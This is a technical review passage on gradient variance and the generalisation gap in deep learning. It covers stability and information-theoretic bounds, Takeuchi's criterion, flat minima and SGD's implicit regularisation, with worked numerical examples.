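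Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, remove this bias by averaging gᵢ·gⱼ only over pairs of different examples. In a batch of b examples, this average equals the squared mean gradient minus the batch's variance divided by b − 1. Their rule updates a parameter only if this difference, computed for that parameter alone, is positive. They tested a version of Adam that uses the rule on modular division, a task where networks often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. It reached 95 per cent accuracy on held-out examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for the standard optimiser. This suggests that noisy updates contribute to memorisation, but the derivation assumes fresh batches, and this network trained repeatedly on the same examples.

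*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) also presents an optimiser based on the formula. The optimiser scales updates so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate training, and it outperformed established optimisers on five image benchmarks. However, the test images came from different kinds of sources than the training images, whereas the formula assumes that both come from the same distribution.

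### How well the formula fits real networks

Roberts left out experimental results, but Liu and colleagues tested their version of the formula. It assumes that the learning rate is small and that the mean gradients on the training and test sets have the same distribution. They call the second assumption the "non-overfitting limit" and expect it to hold only early in training.

Liu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. They varied the network's width, the number of training examples (from 1,000 to 15,000) and the share of labels they randomised (from none to half). For each combination they drew ten training sets, then compared the measured ratio of test to training improvement with the ratio predicted from the gradients. The two ratios nearly matched after 20 epochs. They later diverged, but were still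 strongly correlated after 2,500 epochs, when training had converged. On CIFAR-10 the match was imperfect from the start, which Liu and colleagues attribute to batch normalisation.

The correlation late in training is weaker evidence than the match early in training. It is computed across networks with very different amounts of data and label noise, and each of these should move the measured and predicted ratios in the same direction. A strong correlation therefore doesn't show that the formula can predict how the ratio changes in one network as it begins to overfit.

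The GSNR separates real learning from pure memorisation in an extreme case. Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR images with either real or random labels, and training loss reached zero in both cases. The average GSNR rose early and stayed high with real labels, but stayed low throughout with random labels. Gradient size alone could not distinguish the two cases at the end of training, because gradients shrink in both as the residuals vanish. In a small regression network, freezing the first layer prevented the early rise in GSNR, which suggests that the rise comes from learning useful features.

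### Training on fresh data

For small steps, Roberts's averages are exact only if the current parameters are independent of the training examples. This holds for the first step from random initial weights. *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"* points out that it holds afterwards only if training never reuses an example. In such one-pass training, the formula applies at every step, with N replaced by the size of the fresh batch.

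*Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) uses the same independence to argue that one-pass training should not overfit. The loss on a fresh batch is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, so each step follows the gradient of the test loss on average. The formula is therefore most reliable in one-pass training, where overfitting is least likely. Most language-model pretraining assumes a single pass, according to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026).

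One-pass training still improves the loss on a batch more than the loss on new data, but this advantage can fade. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured the loss of fully trained language models on every training batch. On early batches, the models did about as well as on unseen text. In one run, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of training, and the final model did worse on batches from after the drop than on those from shortly before it. This fits the factor η in Roberts's formula, because a smaller step gives its batch a smaller advantage. The match is only qualitative, since these models were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent.

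In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) construct problems in which one pass of SGD achieves the best possible rate for the test loss, but a second pass over the same examples with the same learning rate ruins it. They also prove that one-pass SGD can have a large generalisation gap despite its good test loss. Both results come from worst-case problems designed to make SGD generalise poorly.

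Reusing training data harms ordinary image classifiers much less. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained networks for 100 epochs on 50,000 synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and trained identical networks for the same number of steps on 5 million images, each used once. The two groups' test errors stayed close until the first group had nearly fit its training data, even when reuse had given that group a large generalisation gap. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the final test errors were often within 3 per cent of each other.

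Most experiments on gradient variance and overfitting reuse training data. In the CIFAR runs in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, reuse begins after only 0.5 per cent of training. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards training language models with many passes over a fixed collection of text, where continued training eventually raises the loss on held-out text.

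### Later steps on the same data

Once the parameters depend on the training set, the training and test gradients differ systematically. Roberts's expression for the change in the gap before averaging still holds for small steps:

η ḡ·(ḡ − h).

Let G_train and G_test be the average values of ḡ and h, which are no longer equal. If ḡ still has a variance of tr Σ_train/N around its average, and is independent of h, the expected growth of the gap is

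η tr Σ_train/N + η G_train·(G_train − G_test).

Roberts's paper has the last bracket in the opposite order, as G_test − G_train. This contradicts the paper's own expression before averaging and gives the correction the wrong sign. Suppose G_train is (0.2, 0), G_test is (−0.1, 0) and η is 0.1. Ignoring the variance term, the step lowers the training loss by 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 and raises the test loss by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The gap therefore widens by 0.006, which matches the derived correction. The printed version gives a change of −0.006.

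With the correction, the formula can describe overfitting in the narrow sense. For small steps, the test loss starts to rise when ḡ·h becomes negative, which happens when the training gradient points against the test gradient. The gradient variance does not indicate when this occurs. Roberts suggests the difference between the training and test gradients as a new statistic for overfitting, but measuring it requires held-out examples, and gradient statistics were attractive mainly because they avoided those.

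Even the corrected formula can fail, because it treats the training gradients as independent draws around G_train. At a minimum of the training loss, ḡ is zero, so full-batch gradient descent stops and the gap stops growing, but the variance can still be large. The earlier pair of gradients, (3, 0) and (−3, 0), has a variance of 9, so according to the variance term alone, the gap would keep widening by 4.5η at every step.

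### Why variance does not give the present gap

In Roberts's formula, the gradient variance sets how fast the generalisation gap grows, so the size of the gap depends on all the training up to that point. If the gap starts at zero and widens by 0.05 per step, it is 0.10 after two steps and 0.50 after ten, even if the variance is the same at both points.

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, extend this reasoning to a whole training run, including runs that reuse data. They estimate the gap by asking how much higher the loss on each training example would be if training had left that example out. For gradient descent with very small steps, this estimate changes at the rate

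tr Σ/(N − 1) − c × gap,

where Σ is now the covariance over the training set. The contraction factor c measures how strongly the examples that the two training runs share pull their losses back together. Variance widens the gap, and contraction narrows it.

The two can balance in linear regression. In a large problem with half as many parameters as training examples and label noise of variance 1, Yang and Chaudhari's formulas imply that the variance term settles at 0.25 and the contraction factor at 1/3. The gap stops growing at 0.75, because 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25, even though the variance stays positive. In a regression with more parameters than examples, both terms fall towards zero as the model interpolates, leaving the gap that has already built up.

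The distinction also explains why doubling the weights of a normalised layer can cut its contribution to tr Σ to a quarter without changing the gap. At the same learning rate, the next step changes the layer's effect on the outputs a quarter as much, so the layer widens the gap a quarter as fast.

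## Bounds and estimates of the generalisation gap built from gradients

We can't simply add up the one-step formula over a whole run, because it assumes that the parameters are independent of the training examples. Theorems about whole runs have to allow for the parameters' dependence on those examples. Most give an upper bound on the expected gap, while a few results estimate the gap itself. Gradient norms or variances appear in nearly all of them.

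### Replacing one training example

An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the result. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) makes this precise by comparing SGD runs on two training sets that differ in a single example. If the expected loss on every possible example differs by at most ε between the two models, the expected generalisation gap is also at most ε. This holds because a training example differs from a test example only in having been used for training, and replacing it with a fresh one removes that difference.

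Their simplest bound is for convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere like a bowl, and for SGD with one example per step. Let L be the largest norm that any example's gradient can have at any parameter values. At each step, both runs draw the same example with probability 1 − 1/N. If the loss is convex and the learning rate is small enough, such a step cannot push the runs further apart. With probability 1/N they draw the example that differs, and each run then moves by at most ηL, which adds at most 2ηL to the distance between them. Over the whole run, the expected distance is therefore at most 2L/N times the sum of the step sizes. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, which supplies another factor of L:

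gap ≤ (2L²/N) × (sum of the step sizes).

If L is 10, N is 50,000 and the step sizes sum to 100, the models end up at most 0.04 apart on average, and the gap is at most 0.4. If L were 20, the bound on the gap would be 1.6.

L is a worst case over all examples and parameters, including ones that never occur in the run. Two runs with the same step sizes therefore have the same bound, even if one has much smaller gradients. If L covers images with every possible label, the bound is also the same for real and random labels, so it must be at least as large as the gap on random labels.

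Neural network losses are not convex, so two runs can drift apart even when they draw the same examples. Hardt and colleagues therefore require step sizes that shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by the step number. Their proof uses the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it first draws the one example that differs between the two training sets. They could not prove any reasonable form of stability for full-batch gradient descent on non-convex losses.

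They also trained pairs of networks on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' parameters tended to rise with the generalisation gap, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. The distance grew more slowly than linearly even where the theory allows exponential growth, so they call their bounds pessimistic. These experiments support the link between the gap and both step size and parameter distance, but they do not test whether larger gradients widen the gap.

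Hardt and colleagues point out that gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length, caps L. However, clipping shortens the steps but leaves the loss just as steep, so it affects only one of the two factors of L. In the example above, clipping at 1 would reduce the bound from 0.4 to 0.04 at best.

### Adding up information along the path

Information-theoretic bounds replace the worst-case L with gradients from the actual run. They start from the mutual information I between the final parameters and the training set, which measures how much the parameters reveal about the examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the basic inequality is

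gap ≤ √(I/(2N)).

If the parameters reveal 500 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) about 50,000 examples, the gap is at most √0.005, or 0.07.

The parameters from plain SGD could in principle encode the whole training set, which would make the inequality useless. Many proofs therefore concern stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with Gaussian noise added to the parameters at every step. The noise makes small differences between steps harder to detect. If a step differs by a distance d from a prediction made without some of the data, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, that step adds at most d²/(2σ²) nats of information. For example, if the actual and predicted gradients differ by 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, then d = 0.3. With σ = 0.1, the step adds at most 4.5 nats, and doubling σ reduces this to about 1.1.

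Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, give another reason for the noise. When a run without noise comes close to a ridge between two valleys of the loss, changing one training example could send it into a different valley. With noise, the run may enter either valley anyway, and changing one example only slightly alters the probabilities.

One of their bounds sums the squared norms of the batch gradients along the path, weighted by the learning rate. With weight decay, the contribution of early steps fades exponentially. They expected this to keep the bound small, because the large gradients come early and the later ones shrink as training converges. They also note that SGD needs many more steps to fit random labels than real ones, so a bound that grows during training could in principle distinguish the two cases.

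Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, obtain tighter bounds by predicting each step from all the training examples except one. The prediction is wrong only if the batch contains the missing example, and the error grows with the difference between that example's gradient and the average gradient of the others. They call this error the incoherence. Its square, averaged over the choice of missing example, is proportional to tr Σ, so gradient variance replaces the squared gradient norm in the bound, and the part of the gradient shared by all examples no longer contributes.

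In their experiments on several data sets and architectures, the squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norm. Part of this difference comes from the definition, because one example supplies only 1/B of a batch gradient. They conclude that the dependence of earlier bounds on the squared norm is "spurious".

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) refines the bound to also account for what earlier steps have revealed. It multiplies each squared incoherence by the squared error of a guess, based on the run so far, about whether the example was in the training set. Once the guess is nearly certain, even a very unusual gradient adds almost nothing to the bound.

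*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to plain SGD by adding the noise only in the proof. The bound has to account for the difference between the real parameters and the imaginary noisy ones, so it also includes how much the noise would change the gradients along the path and how much it would change the loss at the end. More noise hides more information but changes the loss more. Doubling the noise level σ halves the part of the bound due to gradient variance, but can quadruple the part due to the change in the final loss.

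The variance in their bound is the mean squared distance between the batch gradient and the average gradient over all possible data, not over the training set. Computing it exactly would require knowing the data distribution. This variance can also be much larger than tr Σ/B when training reuses examples, because the training gradients then differ systematically from those on new data.

### Variance along the training path

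The bound in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses gradient variance without adding noise. Apart from a term that vanishes for small learning rates, it is

gap ≤ (2γ′V/√N) × Σₜ (fall in training loss at step t) × √(1 + tr Σ/‖ḡ‖²).

The ratio tr Σ/‖ḡ‖² is the gradient noise scale, so a fall in training loss counts for more when the gradients vary widely. The factor V is the largest value, during the run, of ‖ḡ‖ divided by the typical difference between the contributions to ḡ from two random halves of the training set. It has the opposite effect, because the halves differ more when the gradients vary more, which makes V smaller.

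Fu and colleagues mention that V falls as the variance rises, but the effect is stronger than they suggest. The typical difference between the halves is about √((‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ)/N). For a single step, V is therefore about √N/√(1 + tr Σ/‖ḡ‖²). This cancels both the square root in the sum and the 1/√N in front of it, leaving 2γ′ times the fall in training loss.

The variance can also raise γ′, because this factor depends on the subset of examples whose gradients point most strongly in one direction, but that only loosens the bound. The theorem assumes that the gradient on new data is at most γ times as long as the training gradient, and γ′ is at least γ. This assumption alone implies that a small step widens the gap by at most (1 + γ) times the fall in training loss. If γ is at least 1, the theorem's bound is never tighter than this limit.

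The cancellation is incomplete over a whole run because V takes its value from the step with the lowest noise scale. If the noise scale is 99 at that step and 9,999 later, reductions in training loss at the later steps count √(10,000/100) = 10 times as much. The bound therefore depends on how much the noise scale rises during the run and hardly at all on its overall level.

In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues omit γ′ and V and compute only the sum, divided by √N. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this quantity tracked the generalisation gap during training, and both rose when they randomised more of the labels. The match during training is weak evidence, because the sum grows whenever the training loss falls, which is usually when the gap grows. The sum also grew much faster per unit of training loss late in training, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting, but the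 noise scale also rises in runs without overfitting.

### Why a norm in an upper bound is not a diagnostic

An upper bound of 0.4 is compatible with any gap below 0.4. Suppose one network has a bound of 0.4 and a gap of 0.3, while another has larger gradients, a bound of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. Both satisfy the theorem, but ranking them by gradient size would put them in the wrong order. A small enough bound guarantees a small gap, but a large one may only mean that the proof is loose. Using large gradients as a warning would therefore also require a lower bound, or direct evidence that the gap rises with them. Hardt and colleagues left open whether slow training necessarily leads to worse generalisation.

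The bounds also depend on the method of proof. Negrea and colleagues replaced squared gradient norms with much smaller quantities without changing the networks. The bound by Neu and colleagues improves with larger batches, although they note that larger batches tend to do worse in practice.

Path-based bounds add up contributions from the whole training run, so the gradients at the end are only a small part of the total. A network that has memorised random labels can finish with tiny gradients even if the sum over the run is large.

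### Estimating how the gap accumulates

Yang and Chaudhari estimate the generalisation gap instead of bounding it. In their equation, gradient variance adds to the gap at each step, and each addition fades over the rest of the run at a rate that depends on the contraction factor.

In a toy problem with only two possible data points, a fully trained model makes no errors once its training set contains both. The true gap therefore shrinks roughly like 2⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of training examples. Yang and Chaudhari's method recovers this rate, a large improvement on information-theoretic bounds, which shrink only like 1/N. With 20 examples, 2⁻ᴺ is about one in a million, while 1/N is one in 20.

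For real networks, they measure the contraction factor by training on many reduced data sets. In one experiment they made 100 of these, each missing 100 of 50,000 handwritten digits. They then compare their results with published bounds:

| Method | Network and task | Training examples | Bound or estimate | Measured on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Convolutional, ten digits | 55,000 | 1.25 (loss) | 0.02 (error) |
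| Negrea and colleagues | Convolutional, ten digits | 55,000 | 0.25 (loss) | 0.02 (error) |
| Yang and Chaudhari | Fully connected, two classes of digits | 50,000 | 0.052 (loss) | 0.045 (loss) |
| Yang and Chaudhari | Fully connected, ten digits | 1,100 | 0.43 (loss) | 0.42 (loss) |
| Yang and Chaudhari | Fully connected, two CIFAR classes | 2,000 | 0.597 (loss) | 0.580 (loss) |
| Yang and Chaudhari | Small vision transformer, two CIFAR classes | 2,000 | 0.529 (loss) | 0.546 (loss) |

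The first two rows compare a bound on the loss with a measured error rate, so they overstate or understate how loose the bound is by an unknown amount. Yang and Chaudhari's own figures are much closer to the measured losses. Their figure for the transformer is slightly too low, so it can be an estimate of the expected loss but not a valid upper bound on it.

This close agreement mainly confirms that leaving out examples works well and that the equation correctly describes how the result builds up. It does not show that gradient variance alone predicts the gap, because the contraction factor comes from comparing losses with and without the missing examples, which is already an estimate of the gap. A single ordinary run gives the variance but not the contraction factor.

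Another of their experiments shows why the whole path matters. They trained the same network to separate even from odd digits, with either real or random labels, and stopped both runs when the residuals had reached the same overall size. The gap was 0.118 with real labels and 1.372 with random labels. In their analysis, the final gap depends on how the vector of initial residuals aligns with directions that contribute different amounts to the gap. The 5 per cent of directions that contribute least held 87 per cent of the initial residual for real labels, but only 8 per cent for random ones.

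### Takeuchi's information criterion

A much older estimate needs only the trained model, with no record of the path. Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, combines gradient variance with curvature:

gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/N.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. C is the covariance matrix of the per-sample gradients.

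The formula follows from the sampling error in the training gradient. At the parameters that are best for new data, the average gradient over all possible data is zero, so the training gradient is just a random error e with covariance C/N. Training moves the parameters by −H⁻¹e to reach the minimum of the training loss. If both losses are roughly quadratic with the same curvature, this move lowers the training loss by ½eᵀH⁻¹e and raises the test loss by the same amount. The gap is the sum of the two changes, eᵀH⁻¹e, which averages tr(H⁻¹C)/N.

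In a model with ten parameters and 1,000 training examples where C = H, H⁻¹C is the identity matrix, its trace is 10, and the estimated gap is 10/1,000 = 0.01. C equals H when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and the estimate is then the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. If C were four times as large and H stayed the same, the estimate would be 0.04. If the curvature H were also four times as large, the estimate would return to 0.01, so the same gradient variance can go with very different gaps.

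Dividing by the curvature also solves the problem of rescaled weights, because C and H change in step and tr(H⁻¹C) stays the same.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, tested the criterion on neural networks and concluded that it estimates the gap better than flatness or a measure of the network's sensitivity to changes in its input. According to Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime*, the test covered only two-layer networks with at most a few hundred parameters. Thomas and colleagues define H and C over the true data distribution, so computing them faithfully requires data beyond the training set.

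Scaling up is difficult because both matrices have one row and one column per parameter. Naganuma and colleagues estimated that an exact calculation on a ResNet8 would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory. They used approximations and trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four data sets. The estimates correlated well with the gap for networks close to the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which a network is so wide that its sensitivities barely change during training. The correlation disappeared outside this regime, where networks learn new features.

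The derivation assumes a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. This doesn't hold for large networks that interpolate, which usually have many more parameters than training examples. Their parameters can therefore move in many directions without changing any training prediction. The curvature in those directions is zero, so H has no inverse. To avoid this problem, Thomas and colleagues ignore directions with very low curvature, and Naganuma and colleagues describe adding a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

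Neither remedy stops C from vanishing along with the residuals when it is computed on the training set. Suppose a network with two classes gives every training label a probability of 0.99. Each residual is 0.01, so C is proportional to 0.01² = 0.0001. If one ignores the curvature of the network's outputs, H is proportional to the curvature of the cross-entropy, which is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. C is then about 0.01 times H. At most N directions have curvature, one for each example, so the trace is at most about 0.01 × N. Dividing by N gives an estimated gap of at most about 0.01.

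If the labels are random, the true gap is far larger. With two equally likely classes, any classifier's expected cross-entropy on new random labels is at least 0.69, and the training loss is 0.01, so the gap is at least 0.68. The criterion could still rank some networks correctly, because it can correlate with the gap even if its estimates are the wrong size. C would not vanish if it were computed on held-out examples, because the wrong predictions have large residuals, but anyone with labelled held-out examples can measure the gap directly.

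## Gradient variance, flat minima and the regularising effect of SGD

Gradient variance and curvature are separate inputs to Takeuchi's criterion, but they are closely related late in training. This matters because many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better than sharp ones. If low gradient variance accompanied flatness, and SGD favoured low variance, that could explain both why variance might predict the generalisation gap and why small batches often produce better networks.

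### Variance and curvature at the end of training

The relation is simplest for squared loss. Let f be the network's output on an example and r its residual, so that the loss is ½r² and the gradient is r∇f. The matrix of second derivatives is ∇f∇fᵀ plus a term proportional to r, which is negligible when residuals are small. The Hessian H is then the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the training set. At a minimum the mean gradient is zero, so the gradient covariance Σ is the average of r²∇f∇fᵀ. If all residuals have the same size r, then

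Σ = r²H, and tr Σ = r² × tr H.

With residuals of r = 0.1 and a curvature trace of 1,000, the gradient variance is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Another network with the same residuals but a curvature trace of 500 has a variance of 5. Both have a training loss of 0.005, and the one with the lower variance is flatter.

This comparison fails when the losses differ. A network with residuals of 0.01 and a curvature trace of 5,000 is sharper than either of these, yet its gradient variance is only 0.5. Gradient variance depends on the squared residuals, so it mostly reflects the loss when networks have unequal losses. Thomas and colleagues give a simpler example, a model that estimates the mean of some data by minimising squared loss. Its curvature is the same whatever the data, but its gradient variance at the minimum equals the variance of the data.

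Residuals in real networks vary in size, so the gradient variance is the average of r²‖∇f‖². If residual size is unrelated to the sensitivity ‖∇f‖, this is about 2L × tr H, where L is the training loss. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) finds this proportionality to the loss in many models, and attributes the alignment between noise and curvature to examples having similar sensitivities. It proves a lower bound on the alignment for linear networks and random features models, and supports it with experiments on other networks.

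When examples differ in sensitivity, gradient variance can vary widely even at equal loss and curvature. Suppose ‖∇f‖² is 1,900 for half the examples and 100 for the rest, and r² is 0.019 for one half and 0.001 for the other. The curvature trace is 1,000 and the loss 0.005, as before. The variance is 18.1 if the large residuals fall on the sensitive examples and 1.9 if they fall on the insensitive ones. Rescaling the weights can also change both variance and curvature without changing any prediction, so low variance is at best a rough sign of flatness.

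### Hessian, Fisher matrix and gradient covariance

For cross-entropy, the usual argument linking gradient variance to curvature uses a third matrix, the Fisher information matrix. Like the gradient covariance near a minimum, it is an average of ggᵀ over examples, but each gradient g is computed with a label drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities instead of the true label.

The two-class network of the previous section, which gave every training label a probability of 0.99, shows the difference. Without the sensitivities, its gradient covariance was 0.0001 and its Hessian 0.0099. The Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the network's own predictions, so the residual is 0.01 for 99 per cent of draws and 0.99 for the other 1 per cent. The average squared residual is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099, the same as the Hessian. The gradient covariance would equal this only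 if 1 per cent of the training labels differed from the network's prediction, as its confidence implies. The covariance rises with that percentage.

*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) argues that the Hessian, the Fisher matrix and the gradient covariance nearly coincide late in training, because noise dominates the mean gradient and the network is close to the truth. Thomas and colleagues measured all three in small networks, using images shrunk to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute each matrix exactly. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix were very close. The gradient covariance soon pointed in almost the same directions but was larger, as one would expect if the networks were confidently wrong on some examples. It could differ greatly from the Fisher matrix even when the training loss was low.

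Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object to the usual argument because each training image has one fixed label, so the network's probabilities match the training data only when every label has a probability of 1, which requires infinite weights. They also point out that variance and curvature have different units, so any constant of proportionality must have the units of a loss, as the factor 2L above does. In the fully connected layers they examined, the variance in each direction grew as a power of the curvature. The exponent was about 1 for squared loss and above 1 for cross-entropy, and they prove that it cannot exceed 2. With an exponent of 1.5, a direction with four times the curvature has eight times the variance. This relationship is between directions within one network, so it doesn't imply that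 a network with more variance is sharper.

### How SGD penalises variance

Roberts showed that SGD drifts towards parameters with lower gradient variance. He compared two steps of SGD, each on a different half of the training set, with two steps of full-batch descent. To first order in the learning rate η, both move the parameters by the same amount. They differ at second order because SGD computes the gradient of one half after a step on the other half has already moved the parameters. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two halves, then averaging over the order of the halves leaves SGD displaced from full-batch descent by

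−(η²/8) ∇‖g₁ − g₂‖².

SGD therefore ends up closer to parameters where the two halves have similar gradients. Over random training sets, ‖g₁ − g₂‖² averages 4 tr Σ/N. The generalisation gap is expected to grow by η tr Σ/N in one step, and the gradient that SGD follows thus differs from the full-batch gradient, on average, by half the gradient of this expected growth. Adding a quarter of the expected growth to the loss would make full-batch descent imitate SGD.

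A toy problem shows this drift. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and two training examples with losses 1 + uv and 1 − uv. The training loss is 1 everywhere, so full-batch gradient descent never changes the parameters. The per-sample gradients are (v, u) and (−v, −u), with a variance of u² + v². Starting from (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves to (0.9, 0.9) after the first example and to (0.99, 0.99) after the second. Taking the examples in the opposite order leads to the same point. After 100 passes the parameters are about (0.37, 0.37), and the variance has fallen from 2 to 0.27. Sharpness cannot explain this movement, because the training loss is equally flat everywhere.

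Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the analysis to a whole epoch with any batch size B. Averaged over the order of the batches, SGD with a small learning rate ends the epoch close to where descent with infinitely small steps would end on the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖ḡ‖² + (η/4B) × (N − B)/(N − 1) × tr Σ.

If B is half of N, the last term is about η tr Σ/(4N), which agrees with Roberts. If the batch is the whole training set, the last term is zero, and only the penalty on the average gradient remains. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) derived this penalty for ordinary gradient descent. For small batches, the penalty on the variance is about η tr Σ/(4B). With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a variance tr Σ of 500, this penalty is about 0.5 for batches of 25 and 0.05 for batches of 250.

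The derivation assumes that ηN/B is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In their main experiment, on 50,000 images with batches of 32, the best learning rate was 1/64, so ηN/B was about 24. The formula also describes the average over batch orders, and individual runs may end elsewhere.

Even where the formula holds, it does not distinguish between interpolating solutions, because all per-sample gradients, and therefore the penalty, are zero at each of them. The penalty can still change which solution SGD reaches, because it affects the path. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, study a case where the effect persists after the network fits its data. They add fresh random noise to the labels at every step, which keeps the residuals from vanishing. With squared loss,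 SGD then implicitly penalises the sum of ‖∇f‖² over the training examples. At zero training error this sum is N times the curvature trace, so lower variance and greater flatness are equivalent in this setting.

### Is the penalty responsible for SGD's advantage?

Smith and colleagues tested their theory by adding the implicit penalty to the loss explicitly, with strength λ in place of the learning rate. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at a learning rate normally too low for good test accuracy. The penalty improved test accuracy, and the best λ was 1/64, which was also the best learning rate without the penalty. The best learning rate for test accuracy was originally 16 times the best one for training accuracy, but adding the penalty made the same learning rate best for both.

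Another of their experiments separates the penalty from the random noise that mini-batches also cause. They replaced each SGD step with 16 smaller steps on the same batch. To first order, this leaves the noise unchanged for the same total step but cuts the implicit penalty to a sixteenth. Test accuracy fell from 93.5 to 88.8 per cent, even though they tuned the step size for each method. The noise may still matter, although its exact distribution does not seem to. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* that noise from other distributions regularises training effectively if it has the same size and covariance as SGD's.

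*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, December 2025) proposes a reason why lower gradient variance should help generalisation. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with new data by resampling the data already collected. Mini-batches are samples of the training set, so the spread of their gradients indicates how strongly training would react to a different training set. For a solution close to a minimum, Lan and colleagues derive a generalisation gap that depends on the curvature and on how far the solution moves when one training example is replaced. Accumulated gradient variance is one part of their bound on this movement.

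They illustrated the idea with 30 artificial loss functions of two parameters. Every function has a minimum at (7, 7) and another minimum or maximum at one of eight other points. They built each training loss by drawing 30 functions with replacement and averaging them, which sometimes created a misleading minimum where several of the drawn functions shared a second minimum. In one case, the misleading minimum was deeper and wider than the one at (7, 7), but SGD still went to (7, 7), where the gradient variance was lower. Over 100 starting points, SGD had a lower average test loss than full-batch descent, whether or not the full-batch updates included noise independent of the data.

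This is useful because variance and flatness favour different minima, which rarely happens so clearly in a neural network. However, the result depends largely on the construction, because the minimum shared by all the functions is the right answer by design and is also where their gradients are most likely to agree. SGD also did poorly from at least one starting point.

Lan and colleagues then added two explicit penalties to SGD: the gradient variance over the training set, and the squared distance between the current sample's gradient and the average gradient. They tested both on a regression with 40 examples and 100 input variables, only five of which affected the labels. Most penalised runs had a lower test loss than plain SGD. The best test loss with both penalties was 14 per cent lower than with the variance penalty alone. This gain is hard to interpret because the squared distance,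 averaged over randomly drawn examples, equals the gradient variance.

When training a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the researchers penalised only the squared norm of the batch gradient, leaving out the average gradient to save time. Weak penalties consistently lowered the test loss, but strong ones could raise it at higher learning rates.

### Which gradient to penalise

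A gradient penalty acts on the variance only if it uses gradients from small groups of examples. A penalty on the average gradient is zero for gradients that cancel, such as the earlier pair (3, 0) and (−3, 0). *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) adds such a penalty, λ‖∇L‖, to the loss L, which is an average over examples.

Minimising such a penalty directly requires second derivatives, but *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2024) describes a shortcut. One takes a short uphill step of length ρ, computes the gradient there, and mixes it with the ordinary gradient in the proportions λ/ρ and 1 − λ/ρ. If λ equals ρ, only the uphill gradient remains, and the method is sharpness-aware minimisation, a popular way to find flat minima. Penalising gradient length and searching for flat minima can therefore be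 the same algorithm.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, asked whether a penalty could replace mini-batch noise. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch descent, using all 50,000 images at every step. SGD reached 95.70 per cent validation accuracy, but full-batch descent with the same settings reached only 75.42 per cent. Training for 3,000 epochs instead of 300, with a gentler learning-rate schedule, raised this to 87.36 per cent, and clipping the gradient raised it to 93.85. Adding a penalty on the squared gradients of fixed blocks of 128 images and doubling the learning rate raised it to 95.54. Reducing the blocks to 32 images gave 95.68, within 0.02 percentage points of SGD.

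Training longer and more stably thus produced about nine-tenths of the improvement, before the penalty was added. With clipping, the network already had a training loss similar to SGD's, so the further gain of nearly two points from the penalty is an improvement in generalisation. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference (95.81 per cent), as one would expect if SGD already applies it implicitly. Sharpness-aware minimisation did not significantly help full-batch training.

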